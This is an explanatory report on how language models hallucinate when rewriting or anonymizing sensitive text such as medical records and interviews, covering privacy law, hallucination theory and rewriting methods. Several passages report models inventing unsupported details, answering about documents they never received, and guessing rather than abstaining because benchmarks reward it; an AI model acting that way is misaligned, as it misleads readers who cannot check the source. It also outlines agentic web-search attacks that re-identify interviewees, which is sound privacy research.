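# Hallucination when language models rewrite or privatize sensitive text

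## Rewriting sensitive text, and what counts as a hallucination in it

Many organizations hold text about people that would be useful to others, such as doctors' notes, court files, interviews and chatbot logs. Before sharing it, they can use a language model to rewrite it as privatized text, which hides who the text is about or who wrote it. But language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent, plausible statements that are false or that the original doesn't support. A rewritten medical record can therefore hide a patient's identity well and still misreport what happened to her.

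Organizations, researchers and private individuals all have reasons to rewrite sensitive text. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) names healthcare, legal services and public administration as sectors that rely on documents full of personal data. Researchers and AI companies also publish conversations. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) cites LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot logs, and a set of 1,250 interviews from the AI company Anthropic. *NAP²* (Huang, MacLean and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of example rewrites for people who want to remove private details from a message before sending it to a commercial model in the cloud. Someone asking a chatbot for advice can accept small errors about their own life because they know the facts, but a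 researcher studying drug side effects from rewritten records cannot accept such errors.

A small fictional case will make the problem concrete. Suppose a clinic holds this record:

> Maria Lund, 43, a pediatric nurse in Tromsø, stopped taking sertraline in March 2024 after two falls.

Sertraline is a common antidepressant, and Tromsø is a city in northern Norway. A language model with instructions to hide the patient's identity might return this, equally fictional, rewrite:

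> A healthcare worker in her forties stopped taking an antidepressant after a single fall caused by dizziness.

The rewrite is grammatical and medically sensible, and it would be hard to trace to anyone. But it contains two errors, because the record has two falls and no dizziness. A reader who sees only the rewrite cannot find either error.

### Why removing names is not enough

If "Maria Lund" is removed, the record still describes a 43-year-old pediatric nurse, in a city of fewer than 100,000 people, who fell twice and stopped taking a drug in a known month. Her colleagues could probably still recognize her. A name or passport number is a direct identifier, which identifies one person by itself. Age, job and town are quasi-identifiers, which don't name anyone but can together single a person out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, illustrates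 this with a street camera in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on the street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog.

The legal term for a text depends on whether such details remain in it. De-identification is the loosest term and covers any removal or disguise of identifying details. Pseudonymization is a reversible form of it, such as replacing "Maria Lund" with "Patient 0417" and locking the list that matches numbers to names in another office. ERA's *Pseudonymisation* reproduces the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires that nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, such as that list, and that this information is kept separate and under safeguards. The EDPB (2025) made clear that pseudonymized text remains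 personal data, so the GDPR still applies. Utrecht University's *What are pseudonymisation and anonymisation?* cautions that replacing names with codes, as in the Lund record, may not even count as pseudonymization if indirectly identifying details remain.

Text is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, when nobody can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in reality, though not zero, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The same text can meet this standard for one holder and not for another. For example, if a hospital passes patient excerpts to an independent research institute, they may be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the institute. The law is under revision, but EU member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU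 member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

In US health law, de-identification is a legal status that can be reached in two ways. The US health department explains them in *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), and the law firm Foley & Lardner summarizes them in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. Either a qualified expert formally determines that the risk of identification is very small, or the organization removes 18 listed identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the individual. An American hospital and a European one can therefore both label a file "de-identified" and mean different things. The EDPB tells organizations not to describe data as "de-identified" or "anonymous" while the people in it are still identifiable.

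By that standard, many releases that only mask names are mislabelled. The Anthropic interviews show how this happens. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) reports that the script for the general workforce group included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Using a handful of plain-language prompts, Li had a language model with web search match projects described in the interviews with scientists to published papers. In some cases, this identified a single person.

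Two later studies measured how well masking protects against re-identification. In one, Li and colleagues ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 in which it found a person, or a small group such as a paper's authors, with evidence that experts could verify. They then masked names, dates and similar items with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, and attacked again. Of the 53 interviewees, 26 to 40 were still identifiable, depending on the attacking model.

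Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. In a sample of 143 interviews, Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters and reduced average attack success from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one of twelve attacker configurations still named the person in 85.3% of the sample.

Both samples consist of interviews whose subjects an attacker had already identified, so neither percentage is the risk for an average person. Fifty-three in 1,250 is about 4%, and the people behind the synthetic interviews had all put information about themselves on the public internet. The studies do show that masking names usually fails to protect people who are exposed. Wen and Li explain that the identifying details are in ordinary phrasing, such as a role next to a project and a time span, which contains few names to mask.

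Better protection therefore means changing the ordinary sentences that carry what the document is about. Language models can do this, and the rewriting system that Li and colleagues built around them reduced the count to between 0 and 7 of the 53. But unlike a tool that only blanks out names, a model that writes new sentences can add information as well as remove it.

### False of the world, or unsupported by the source

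A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the instruction, the source document and the rewrite so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the rewrite, and repeats. The probability of the next token yₜ is written P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), where y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written and x is the instruction and source document.

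The source document is part of x, so it shifts the probabilities, usually in the right direction, but no step in the loop compares a finished sentence with the record. After "stopped taking an antidepressant after", the words "two", "a" and "several" all have some probability. If the model samples "a", it may go on to write "a single fall", which is wrong but reads as smoothly as the correct wording. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with an input about "Paris 2024" for which a model's associations from training favor "Tokyo".

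Hallucination covers two kinds of error. In what Zhang and colleagues call factuality hallucination, the output conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, such as a historical date. In faithfulness hallucination, the output contradicts the input or adds something the input does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) makes the same distinction and gives an example of contradiction: an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it.

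A rewrite can make either error without the other. Dizziness is a known side effect of sertraline, so a rewrite that added this fact to the Lund record would be factually correct but would still include something the record's author never wrote. If the clinician typed "March" when the true month was May, a rewrite that keeps "March" is factually wrong but faithful to its source.

Faithfulness is the standard that matters for rewriting, because readers rely on the rewrite instead of the record to learn what the record contains. Most of what a sensitive document contains also can't be checked against anything but the document itself. A fact-checker can look up the Ebola vaccine, but no reference work lists how often a particular nurse in Tromsø fell.

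The definition needs one adjustment for privacy work. Zhang and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model ignores part of its input. That is reasonable for question answering, but here it would make every deletion a failure, and removing details is a main purpose of a privacy rewrite. A faithful rewrite asserts nothing false about the source, but it may omit details or state them more broadly. An unsupported addition makes a rewrite unfaithful even if it happens to be true of the patient, because the rewrite presents it as part of the record.

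A record can support a statement without using the same words. The record here mentions sertraline but never uses the word "antidepressant", which anyone who knows what sertraline is can infer. This kind of support is called entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. In practice, the guarantee depends on some shared background knowledge, and people can disagree about how much to allow.

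### Omission, generalization, substitution and invention

A detail in the source can meet four fates in a rewrite, and only some of them are errors.

| Change | Example from the Lund record | Does the record support the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "in March 2024" disappears | Yes |
| Generalization | "pediatric nurse" becomes "healthcare worker" | Yes |
| Substitution | "Tromsø" becomes "Bodø", because someone decided on a false town | No, and the publisher knows it |
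| Invention | "caused by dizziness" appears | No, and the publisher does not know it |

People who rewrite text by hand tend to omit or generalize details. In Huang and colleagues' collection, one speaker mentions having two teenage boys and having visited Los Angeles. One human rewrite omits the boys and keeps the trip, and another generalizes the boys to "I have some children", so both remain true to the original.

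Omitting details is safe only if the remaining text stays true. Cutting "stopped" from the Lund record makes it seem that the patient is taking sertraline. Generalization can also make a text false. According to Pilán and colleagues, a truthful replacement must subsume the meaning of the original, so that the original is one case of the broader term, as a pediatric nurse is one case of a healthcare worker. The flawed rewrite replaced "after two falls" with "after a single fall", which fails this requirement because it means there was exactly one. "After a fall" would have been vaguer but still true, since someone who fell twice did fall.

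Substitution deliberately makes a rewrite unfaithful to its source. Whether this does harm depends on which detail changes and how the text will be used. Changing Maria Lund's location to Bodø would not affect a study of side effects, but it would falsify the data in a study of regional prescribing. Pilán and colleagues warn of worse cases, such as replacing a broken arm with bird flu, which could cause serious misreading in medicine or law.

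Readers can't tell a substitution from an invention by looking at the text. "Bodø", a substituted town, and "caused by dizziness", an invented cause of a fall, both look like facts. The publisher can state in a note with the release that all towns are made up, so that sensible readers draw no conclusions from them, but it can't list inventions it doesn't know are there. A rewrite with openly fictional names may therefore mislead less than one with a single accidentally invented cause of a fall.

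### Readers without the source

Readers of privatized text cannot check it against the original, as they could with a summary of a news article. The original is the only document that would expose an error, and it has to be withheld because showing the clinic's record would identify Maria Lund. This difficulty is distinctive to hallucination in privacy rewriting, and a better-written release does not reduce it.

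Fluent writing may make hallucinations in a rewrite harder to notice. Cossio observes that models commonly give no sign that a statement is fabricated. Huang and colleagues want privacy rewrites to avoid black bars and placeholder labels, partly so that an attacker does not notice that the text once held something sensitive, but without these marks honest readers also get no warning that the text was changed.

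Some evidence suggests that people can't reliably tell synthetic interviews from real ones by reading them. Wen and Li showed 30 people a mixture of 50 real and 50 synthetic interviews and collected 300 judgments. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance, and mistook synthetic interviews for real ones in 105 of 150 judgments. The test used whole interviews, but a single false detail in a real interview should, if anything, be harder to spot, since everything around it is genuine.

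So only the organization that holds the source can catch the mistake, and it may not keep the source for long. Text can count as anonymous under the GDPR whether or not the original survives. But the EDPB counts immediate anonymization and deletion in an organization's favor when the organization relies on "legitimate interest", one of the law's grounds for using personal data without consent. This incentive is good for privacy, but if the clinic deletes the Lund record before anyone has compared the two sentences, it can no longer correct the rewrite.

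## Why language models write plausible but false content

The flawed rewrite of the Lund record gave dizziness as the cause of a fall, although the record gives no cause. Such additions come from how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Medical writing often mentions dizziness when a patient on an antidepressant has fallen, so a model that predicts medical writing well will give "caused by dizziness" a fair probability after "a fall", whoever the patient is.

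Language models are useful because probable sentences are often true. Theorists have identified conditions under which a model that writes probable sentences must write some false ones. Their results explain a good deal about false answers to factual questions, but much less about false statements in a rewrite, where the facts are in the prompt.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model must produce false sentences about facts such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, even if its training text contains no errors. Such facts can't be worked out from a rule; someone has to have recorded them.

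The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a certain probability appear in real text about as often as the model generates them. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict text better by rescaling them.

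Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in fresh text will then be absent from the training text, since many one-off facts are a sign that many more exist. To match real text, a calibrated model has to fill about 20% of its output with statements it has never seen. But it can't tell from the training text which unseen statements are true. Far more of them are false, because a person who had lunch in one café could have had it in thousands of others, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

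The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text:

> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from perfect calibration. Suppose that 200,000 of a million documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, miscalibration is 2%, and there are ten million plausible falsehoods for every truth. The last two terms are then 0.00003 and 0.007, so at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.00003 − 0.007, or about 17%, of the model's statements about lunches would be false.

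Statistics alone do not force a model to invent facts that appear many times in its training data. Most references to books and articles, for example, appear in several places. Models were still notorious for inventing them, and Kalai and Vempala suggested other causes, such as models too small to store every title.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could escape by giving up calibration. Mostly it can't. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training text, and they keep two of the earlier assumptions: true statements are rare among possible ones, and the training text gives no hint which unseen statements are true. Let u be the share of a model's output that lies outside its training text, K the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of unseen statements. For any δ between K/U and 1, with a probability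 of at least 1 − δ:

> hallucination rate ≥ u × (1 − K/(δU))

If K is a millionth of U and δ is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that takes 20% of its output from unseen statements then gets at least 19.998% of its output wrong. The size of the training text does not appear in the formula, so collecting more text does not lower this minimum unless it also reduces u. Kalai and Vempala's own bound, under the same two assumptions, weakens as the training text grows, so it does not rule out that more text alone could reduce errors.

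For a small experiment in *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava used 2,350 customer reviews to build simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected as reviews. Models like these mostly produce scrambled phrases, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern ones.

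### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

One-off facts are only one source of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers the others by showing that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

They set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. The task is to label each item. Any language model can serve as the labeler: look up the probability it gives to the statement, and label the statement valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The paper then proves, for a model without a prompt:

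> error rate of the output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of statements above the threshold. For a calibrated model, δ is small.

The factor of 2 comes from how each kind of mistake on the test affects the output. A falsehood labeled "valid" has a probability above 1/E, and the model writes it with that probability. A true statement labeled "error" has too little probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements the same total probability as the training text does. Valid statements below the threshold have a combined probability of at most V/E, so errors account for the rest. Valid statements and errors each make up half of the test, so the error rate in the output is about twice the error rate on the test. A model that mislabels 10% of the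 items will produce errors in roughly 20% of its output.

For facts without any pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, this leads back to the earlier result. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 formula is also more precise than the 2023 one. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the third term of the 2023 formula is 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the formula gives no useful bound. The matching term in the 2025 formula is 2/364, or about 0.005. The sample-size term is about 0.015 with 100 million training examples, so the lower bound on the error rate is 18% minus miscalibration.

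Other errors happen because the model is bad at the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Of the paper's examples, this is the closest to a miscounted fall, because the answer was in the prompt.

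### Why guessing survives further training

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and to stop asserting falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this works less well than it could because the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model gets a higher score on average by guessing, as long as the guess has some chance of being right.

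The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. If a model has a chance c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying this by 1 − t gives c − t, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when c is greater than t.

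| Required confidence t | Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Expected score of a guess that is 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary grading. There, even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest score would leave it out. When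 the questions included the penalty for an error, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

So a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. This doesn't show that scoring rules are why models still hallucinate, because the researchers did not train any model under the new rules. But the incentive to guess is visible in published scores. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

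OpenAI's summary of this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain, although headlines often present the research as proof that it is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Their lower bounds apply to calibrated models, and further training can make a model more reliable while making it less calibrated. The result in *Innovation* is consistent with this because the example program never innovates. But a program that only repeats stored sentences can't rewrite an unpublished medical record, because any acceptable rewrite requires new sentences.

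### When the facts are in the prompt

Maria Lund's two falls in Tromsø are an arbitrary fact, like what someone ate for lunch, and they never appear in the training text. The theorems would predict failure if the model had to recall her medical history, but it only has to read the record in the prompt.

Kalai and Vempala exclude errors that contradict a given source. They see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, since anyone who can check an output against the source can filter out the bad ones. The argument in *Innovation* does not apply to these errors either, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, whereas the record shows that "she fell twice" is right and "she fell once" is wrong.

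The inequality from the 2025 paper is more relevant to rewriting, because Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts. Applied to rewriting, it relates unfaithful output to how badly the model's probabilities separate faithful rewrites from unfaithful ones, so a model that separates them badly will write unfaithful sentences. But the inequality doesn't imply that a model must separate them badly when it has the source text. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for rewriting.

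Abstaining is also easier in a rewrite than in a quiz. Someone who asks for a birthday gets nothing useful from "I don't know", but a rewrite can drop a doubtful detail or state it more broadly, which the privacy task calls for anyway. A rewrite that says only "after a fall" is like answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for a date. But the scoring problem can return if an organization judges rewriting systems by how much detail they keep and does not subtract points for false detail, because a system that guesses will then score higher than one that abstains. This is an inference from the scoring argument, not a measured result.

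### Why a rewrite still departs from its source

The best-tested cause is that expectations from training can override the text in the prompt. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed the second. They then replaced the first statement with one that no longer supported the second. In one altered pair, the first statement is "George Bush resided in Texas" and the second is that he is a politician from Texas. The second statement is true, but it doesn't follow from the first.

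The researchers also asked each model, separately, whether the conclusion was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept an unsupported conclusion if they had judged it true from memory. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered changed little. A model makes the same mistake when it rewrites a patient's record and adds a known side effect that the record doesn't mention.

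These models are old, and effects found in older language models often weaken in newer ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In 44% of cases the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, and in another 34% it had weakened significantly. So the doubling that McKenna and colleagues measured is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how strong it is in a model that a clinic would use today. Their study also tested how models judge sentences, not how they write them.

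In the same study, replacing names with labels such as "location X" led the models to accept fewer unsupported conclusions overall, apparently because the names had prompted them to recall memorized facts. Masking names before a model rewrites a text may therefore make the rewrite more faithful as well as more private. But replacing the names also strengthened a bias toward common wording. Without the names, the three models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept an unsupported conclusion if its wording was more common than that of the statement it was supposed to follow from.

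That bias is a reasonable shortcut in ordinary language because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running. Generalization for privacy also replaces specific terms with general ones, such as "pediatric nurse" with "healthcare worker". But a model that relies on the shortcut might also accept "doctor", which is a common word but a false replacement. McKenna and colleagues did not test privacy rewriting, so this is an inference from their experiment.

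When models write, what they learned in training can also outweigh the source text. Zhang and colleagues tried to counter this by raising the score of every token that appears in the source before the model computes its next-token probabilities. In one variant, the increase is larger when the source changes the model's predictions more. On one-sentence news summaries by Llama3-8B, this variant scored 66.9 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 42.8 to 51.9 for three rival methods.

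The method did much worse on questions whose passage contradicted what the models had learned in training. With the same variant, Llama2-13B answered 26% of these questions correctly, compared with 56% when the passage agreed with its training. The best rival method reached 74% on the contradictory passages. The models tested are small, older open models, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. The method is also hard to use for privacy, because its bonus for the source's own words favors the details that the rewrite is meant to remove.

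When a model rewrites a private record, the expectations it draws on are probably general ones in most cases. No model has memorized the history of an unknown nurse, but it has learned what usually happens to patients like her. With a court file about a politician, the model may also have learned specific facts about the case from the news, so both general expectations and remembered facts can introduce errors.

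A second cause may be the gaps that privacy tools leave. Suppose a tool first turns the Lund record into "stopped taking [DRUG] after [NUMBER] falls", and a language model then has to make it read naturally. The number is no longer in the prompt, so the model can either write "after falls" or guess a likely number. The nearest evidence is from a different task. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports that OpenAI's o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time in the company's own tests. Gap-filling in privacy rewriting is plausible, but that test doesn't demonstrate it, because it involved missing images rather than missing words and o3 is an older model.

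Requiring fluent prose can also lead a model to add unsupported details. Huang and colleagues, as described earlier, want rewrites without black bars or placeholder labels, which leaves no visible way to mark a missing detail. English grammar also requires information that a terse note may not contain. A writer has to choose between "a fall" and "falls", and usually between "he" and "she". Fluent prose joins events with words like "because", while clinical notes often just list them. The Lund record puts the falls before the end of treatment but doesn't state that they led to it, so a rewrite that reads "stopped the drug because of falls" is smoother but adds a causal claim. This explanation, too, is based on reasoning about language, not on experiments.

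Errors can also arise by chance, because the program usually draws tokens at random. Kalai and colleagues list this randomness among the causes that earlier studies identified. The risk of at least one error grows with the number of details in a document. If a rewrite contains 50 details and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Roughly four in ten such rewrites would contain at least one error.

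Developers can reduce the randomness in choosing tokens, and at the extreme the program always takes the most probable one. This prevents it from randomly choosing an improbable token, but doesn't help when the most probable token is wrong, as it may be when what the model learned in training conflicts with the source text. Rewriting methods based on differential privacy instead add randomness deliberately.

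### Recall benchmarks and rewriting

Most available scores for how often current models hallucinate come from questions answered from memory, and those scores have changed quickly. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. When Queen and Zou repeated the test with GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, invented citations had become rare, although some models still produced them. They also found that hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages had become weaker but had not disappeared. The drop in invented citations fits Kalai and Vempala's point that invented references are not statistically inevitable.

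Better models do not remove the errors of earlier ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Moderation and journal review caught only a fraction of them, even though references are among the easiest claims to check.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests both recall and whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so out of 100 questions it got 57 right and about 37 wrong,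 and abstained on about 6. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. Live in the Future mistakenly gives 1.51 because it divides the 86% hallucination rate by the 57% of questions answered correctly.

Even the corrected figure of 37% comes from questions that test what a model remembers without a source, so it is not an error rate for rewriting, where the source is in the prompt. Models may also rank differently at rewriting, because one that guesses freely at obscure facts could still copy accurately from a page, and a cautious one could still misread it. Models used to miss facts in the middle of long inputs, a problem closer to rewriting. Queen and Zou classify this problem as largely gone in newer models, which should help with long case files.

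Recall benchmarks also grade one answer at a time, but a single false claim among dozens can make a medical record unreliable. These benchmarks don't give the model a text to rewrite, so they can't show whether it generalizes carelessly, fills in missing details or adds a cause the source doesn't state. Measuring those errors requires comparing rewrites with their sources, claim by claim.

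## Choosing how to alter the text

Limiting how much of a document a model may change reduces how much someone has to compare with the source afterwards. A masking tool covers a few words and leaves the rest alone, while a model that rewrites the whole document can alter any sentence. Letting a model change more usually hides more identifying details, because many of them are in ordinary phrasing, but it also gives the model more places to add something false.

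### Masking identifiers

A masking tool first looks for spans, meaning stretches of text, that resemble names, places, dates or account numbers. It uses pattern rules and a model trained to recognize such items. It then deletes each span or replaces it with a label for its type. With labels, the Lund record might become:

> [PERSON], [AGE], a pediatric nurse in [LOCATION], stopped taking sertraline in [DATE] after two falls.

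Every word outside the brackets is the clinician's own, so the tool can't add dizziness or leave out a fall. But it can mislabel what it replaces. Lund is also a city in Sweden, so a tool could mistake the surname for a place and return "[PERSON] [LOCATION]", which looks like a patient's name followed by her home town. Pilán and colleagues note that labels are truthful only as far as the classification is accurate.

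Masking hides only the types of detail that the tool looks for. The job, the drug and the two falls remain, which is why so many masked interviews were still traceable in the tests described earlier. Masking also removes information that readers may need. Pilán and colleagues had a program sort 127 documents from the European Court of Human Rights into four groups by content, before and after alteration, and measured how well the two groupings agreed, with 100% being a perfect match. Agreement fell to 30.2% when the identifying spans were deleted and to 64.2% when they were replaced with labels.

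### Generalizing to a broader true term

Generalization keeps more of the content by replacing each span with a broader term. The system that Pilán and colleagues built for this, INTACT, assumes that someone has already marked the identifying spans. It then works as follows:

1. Names and codes become numbered labels such as "PERSON 1", with the same number at every mention. Fixed rules shorten standard dates, so that a full date becomes a month and a month becomes a season.
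2. For each remaining span, a language model reads the sentence and proposes five broader terms, ordered from most specific to most general.
3. The same model then acts as an attacker. It reads the whole edited document with one of the proposed terms in place and makes five guesses at the original wording.
4. If any guess matches, the system rejects that term and tries the next. It keeps the first term that survives, and if none does, it uses the label.

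For "Tromsø", the model might propose "a city in northern Norway", "a Norwegian city", "a Nordic city", "a European city" and "a place". Five guesses at the first would almost certainly include Tromsø. The second might survive, since Oslo, Bergen and other larger cities come to mind first. The record could end up like this:

> PERSON 1, aged 40 to 49, a healthcare worker in a Norwegian city, stopped taking an antidepressant in spring 2024 after two falls.

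In the court documents, INTACT kept the most specific term for 53% of spans and fell back on the label for about 22%. With these replacements, the groupings of the 127 documents agreed at 80.0%, well above the result for labels. Across the full set of 1,268 documents, a model trained on other parts of the court's rulings could match about one in ten to the right person, and INTACT's privacy protection was less than one percentage point worse than deletion's. But that model had no web search, so the result doesn't show how well INTACT would protect against the search-based attacks on the Anthropic interviews.

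The method can still introduce a falsehood, because the attack in step 3 tests privacy but not truth. Suppose the model proposes "a doctor" for "a pediatric nurse". An attacker who reads "a doctor" is less likely to guess the real job, so the method is more likely to keep this false term than a true one. Truthfulness therefore depends on step 2, where the prompt asks for terms that cover the original. Pilán and colleagues used a small model for this, and a human rater still judged 93.2% of the replacements truthful. Fixed rules can also introduce falsehoods. For example, replacing "March" with "spring" is correct in Norway but wrong in Cape Town, where March is in autumn.

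### Substituting invented details

Substitution replaces each detail with a made-up one of the same type. Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, do this with language models that run on an organization's own computers, so that the original text never leaves the building. Their prompt tells the model to go through the text word by word and swap names, addresses, emails and numbers for realistic fakes. Applied to the Lund record, it might produce:

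> Karin Berg, 47, a pediatric nurse in Bodø, stopped taking sertraline in June 2022 after three falls.

The invented name and town are harmless for many purposes, but the third fall is not. The prompt asks the model to replace all numbers, including dates, and one of its examples turns "1st" into "2nd". Changing an order number does little damage in a customer service chat, the kind of text Albanese and colleagues tested. In a medical record, the same instruction would change doses, blood pressures and counts. A clinic that uses substitution needs a list of what the model may replace, and that list should not include clinical numbers.

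The method removed 99% of the annotated personal details in the chats, compared with 56% for Presidio and 65% for a similar Google tool. The annotated details were names, usernames, emails, phone numbers, account and order numbers, street addresses and ZIP codes. The test did not cover quasi-identifiers such as a job or an unusual event, so it doesn't measure whether someone could still recognize the customer.

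Substitutions must also be consistent. If Tromsø becomes Bodø in one paragraph and Narvik in the next, the patient seems to have moved. The published prompt contains only the current message, so a program would have to keep a table of replacements and apply it throughout.

In another version of the method, Presidio first replaces the original details with labels, and a commercial model then replaces the labels with invented details without seeing the originals. Pilán and colleagues observed that this turned Turkish, Polish and British people in the court documents into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans. Only 19.7% of the replacements were truthful, which is unsurprising because substitution isn't meant to preserve the facts. But anyone using the altered files to study which nationalities bring cases to the court would get wrong answers.

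*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses false details for a different purpose, to mislead an attacker. Suppose Maria Lund wrote about her falls on a forum and wanted to hide her job. The system picks a false job, such as "teacher". One model predicts her job from the post and identifies the clues that led to the prediction. A second model rewrites those passages as if a teacher had written them, perhaps changing a night shift into an evening of marking homework. The two steps repeat until the first model's prediction is wrong.

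On 525 synthetic conversations, this cut an attacker's accuracy at guessing attributes such as age, income and occupation from 71.2% to 7.2%. On 196 real Reddit posts, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 12.8%. The planted clues account for a large part of the drop, but not most of it. When Frikha and colleagues ran the synthetic test without a false target, the attacker was right 36.0% of the time, compared with 9.5% when they added one. The 7.2% figure somewhat overstates the protection, because the same small model, Phi-3-small, did both the rewriting and the final attack. With three other rewriting models, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time.

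An automatic judge of text quality scored rewrites with planted clues lower than rewrites without them, because it counted the clues as hallucinations. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer of the text wants the clues there. That is a reasonable answer for someone posting under a pseudonym, but not for a clinic, whose readers will take the record as fact.

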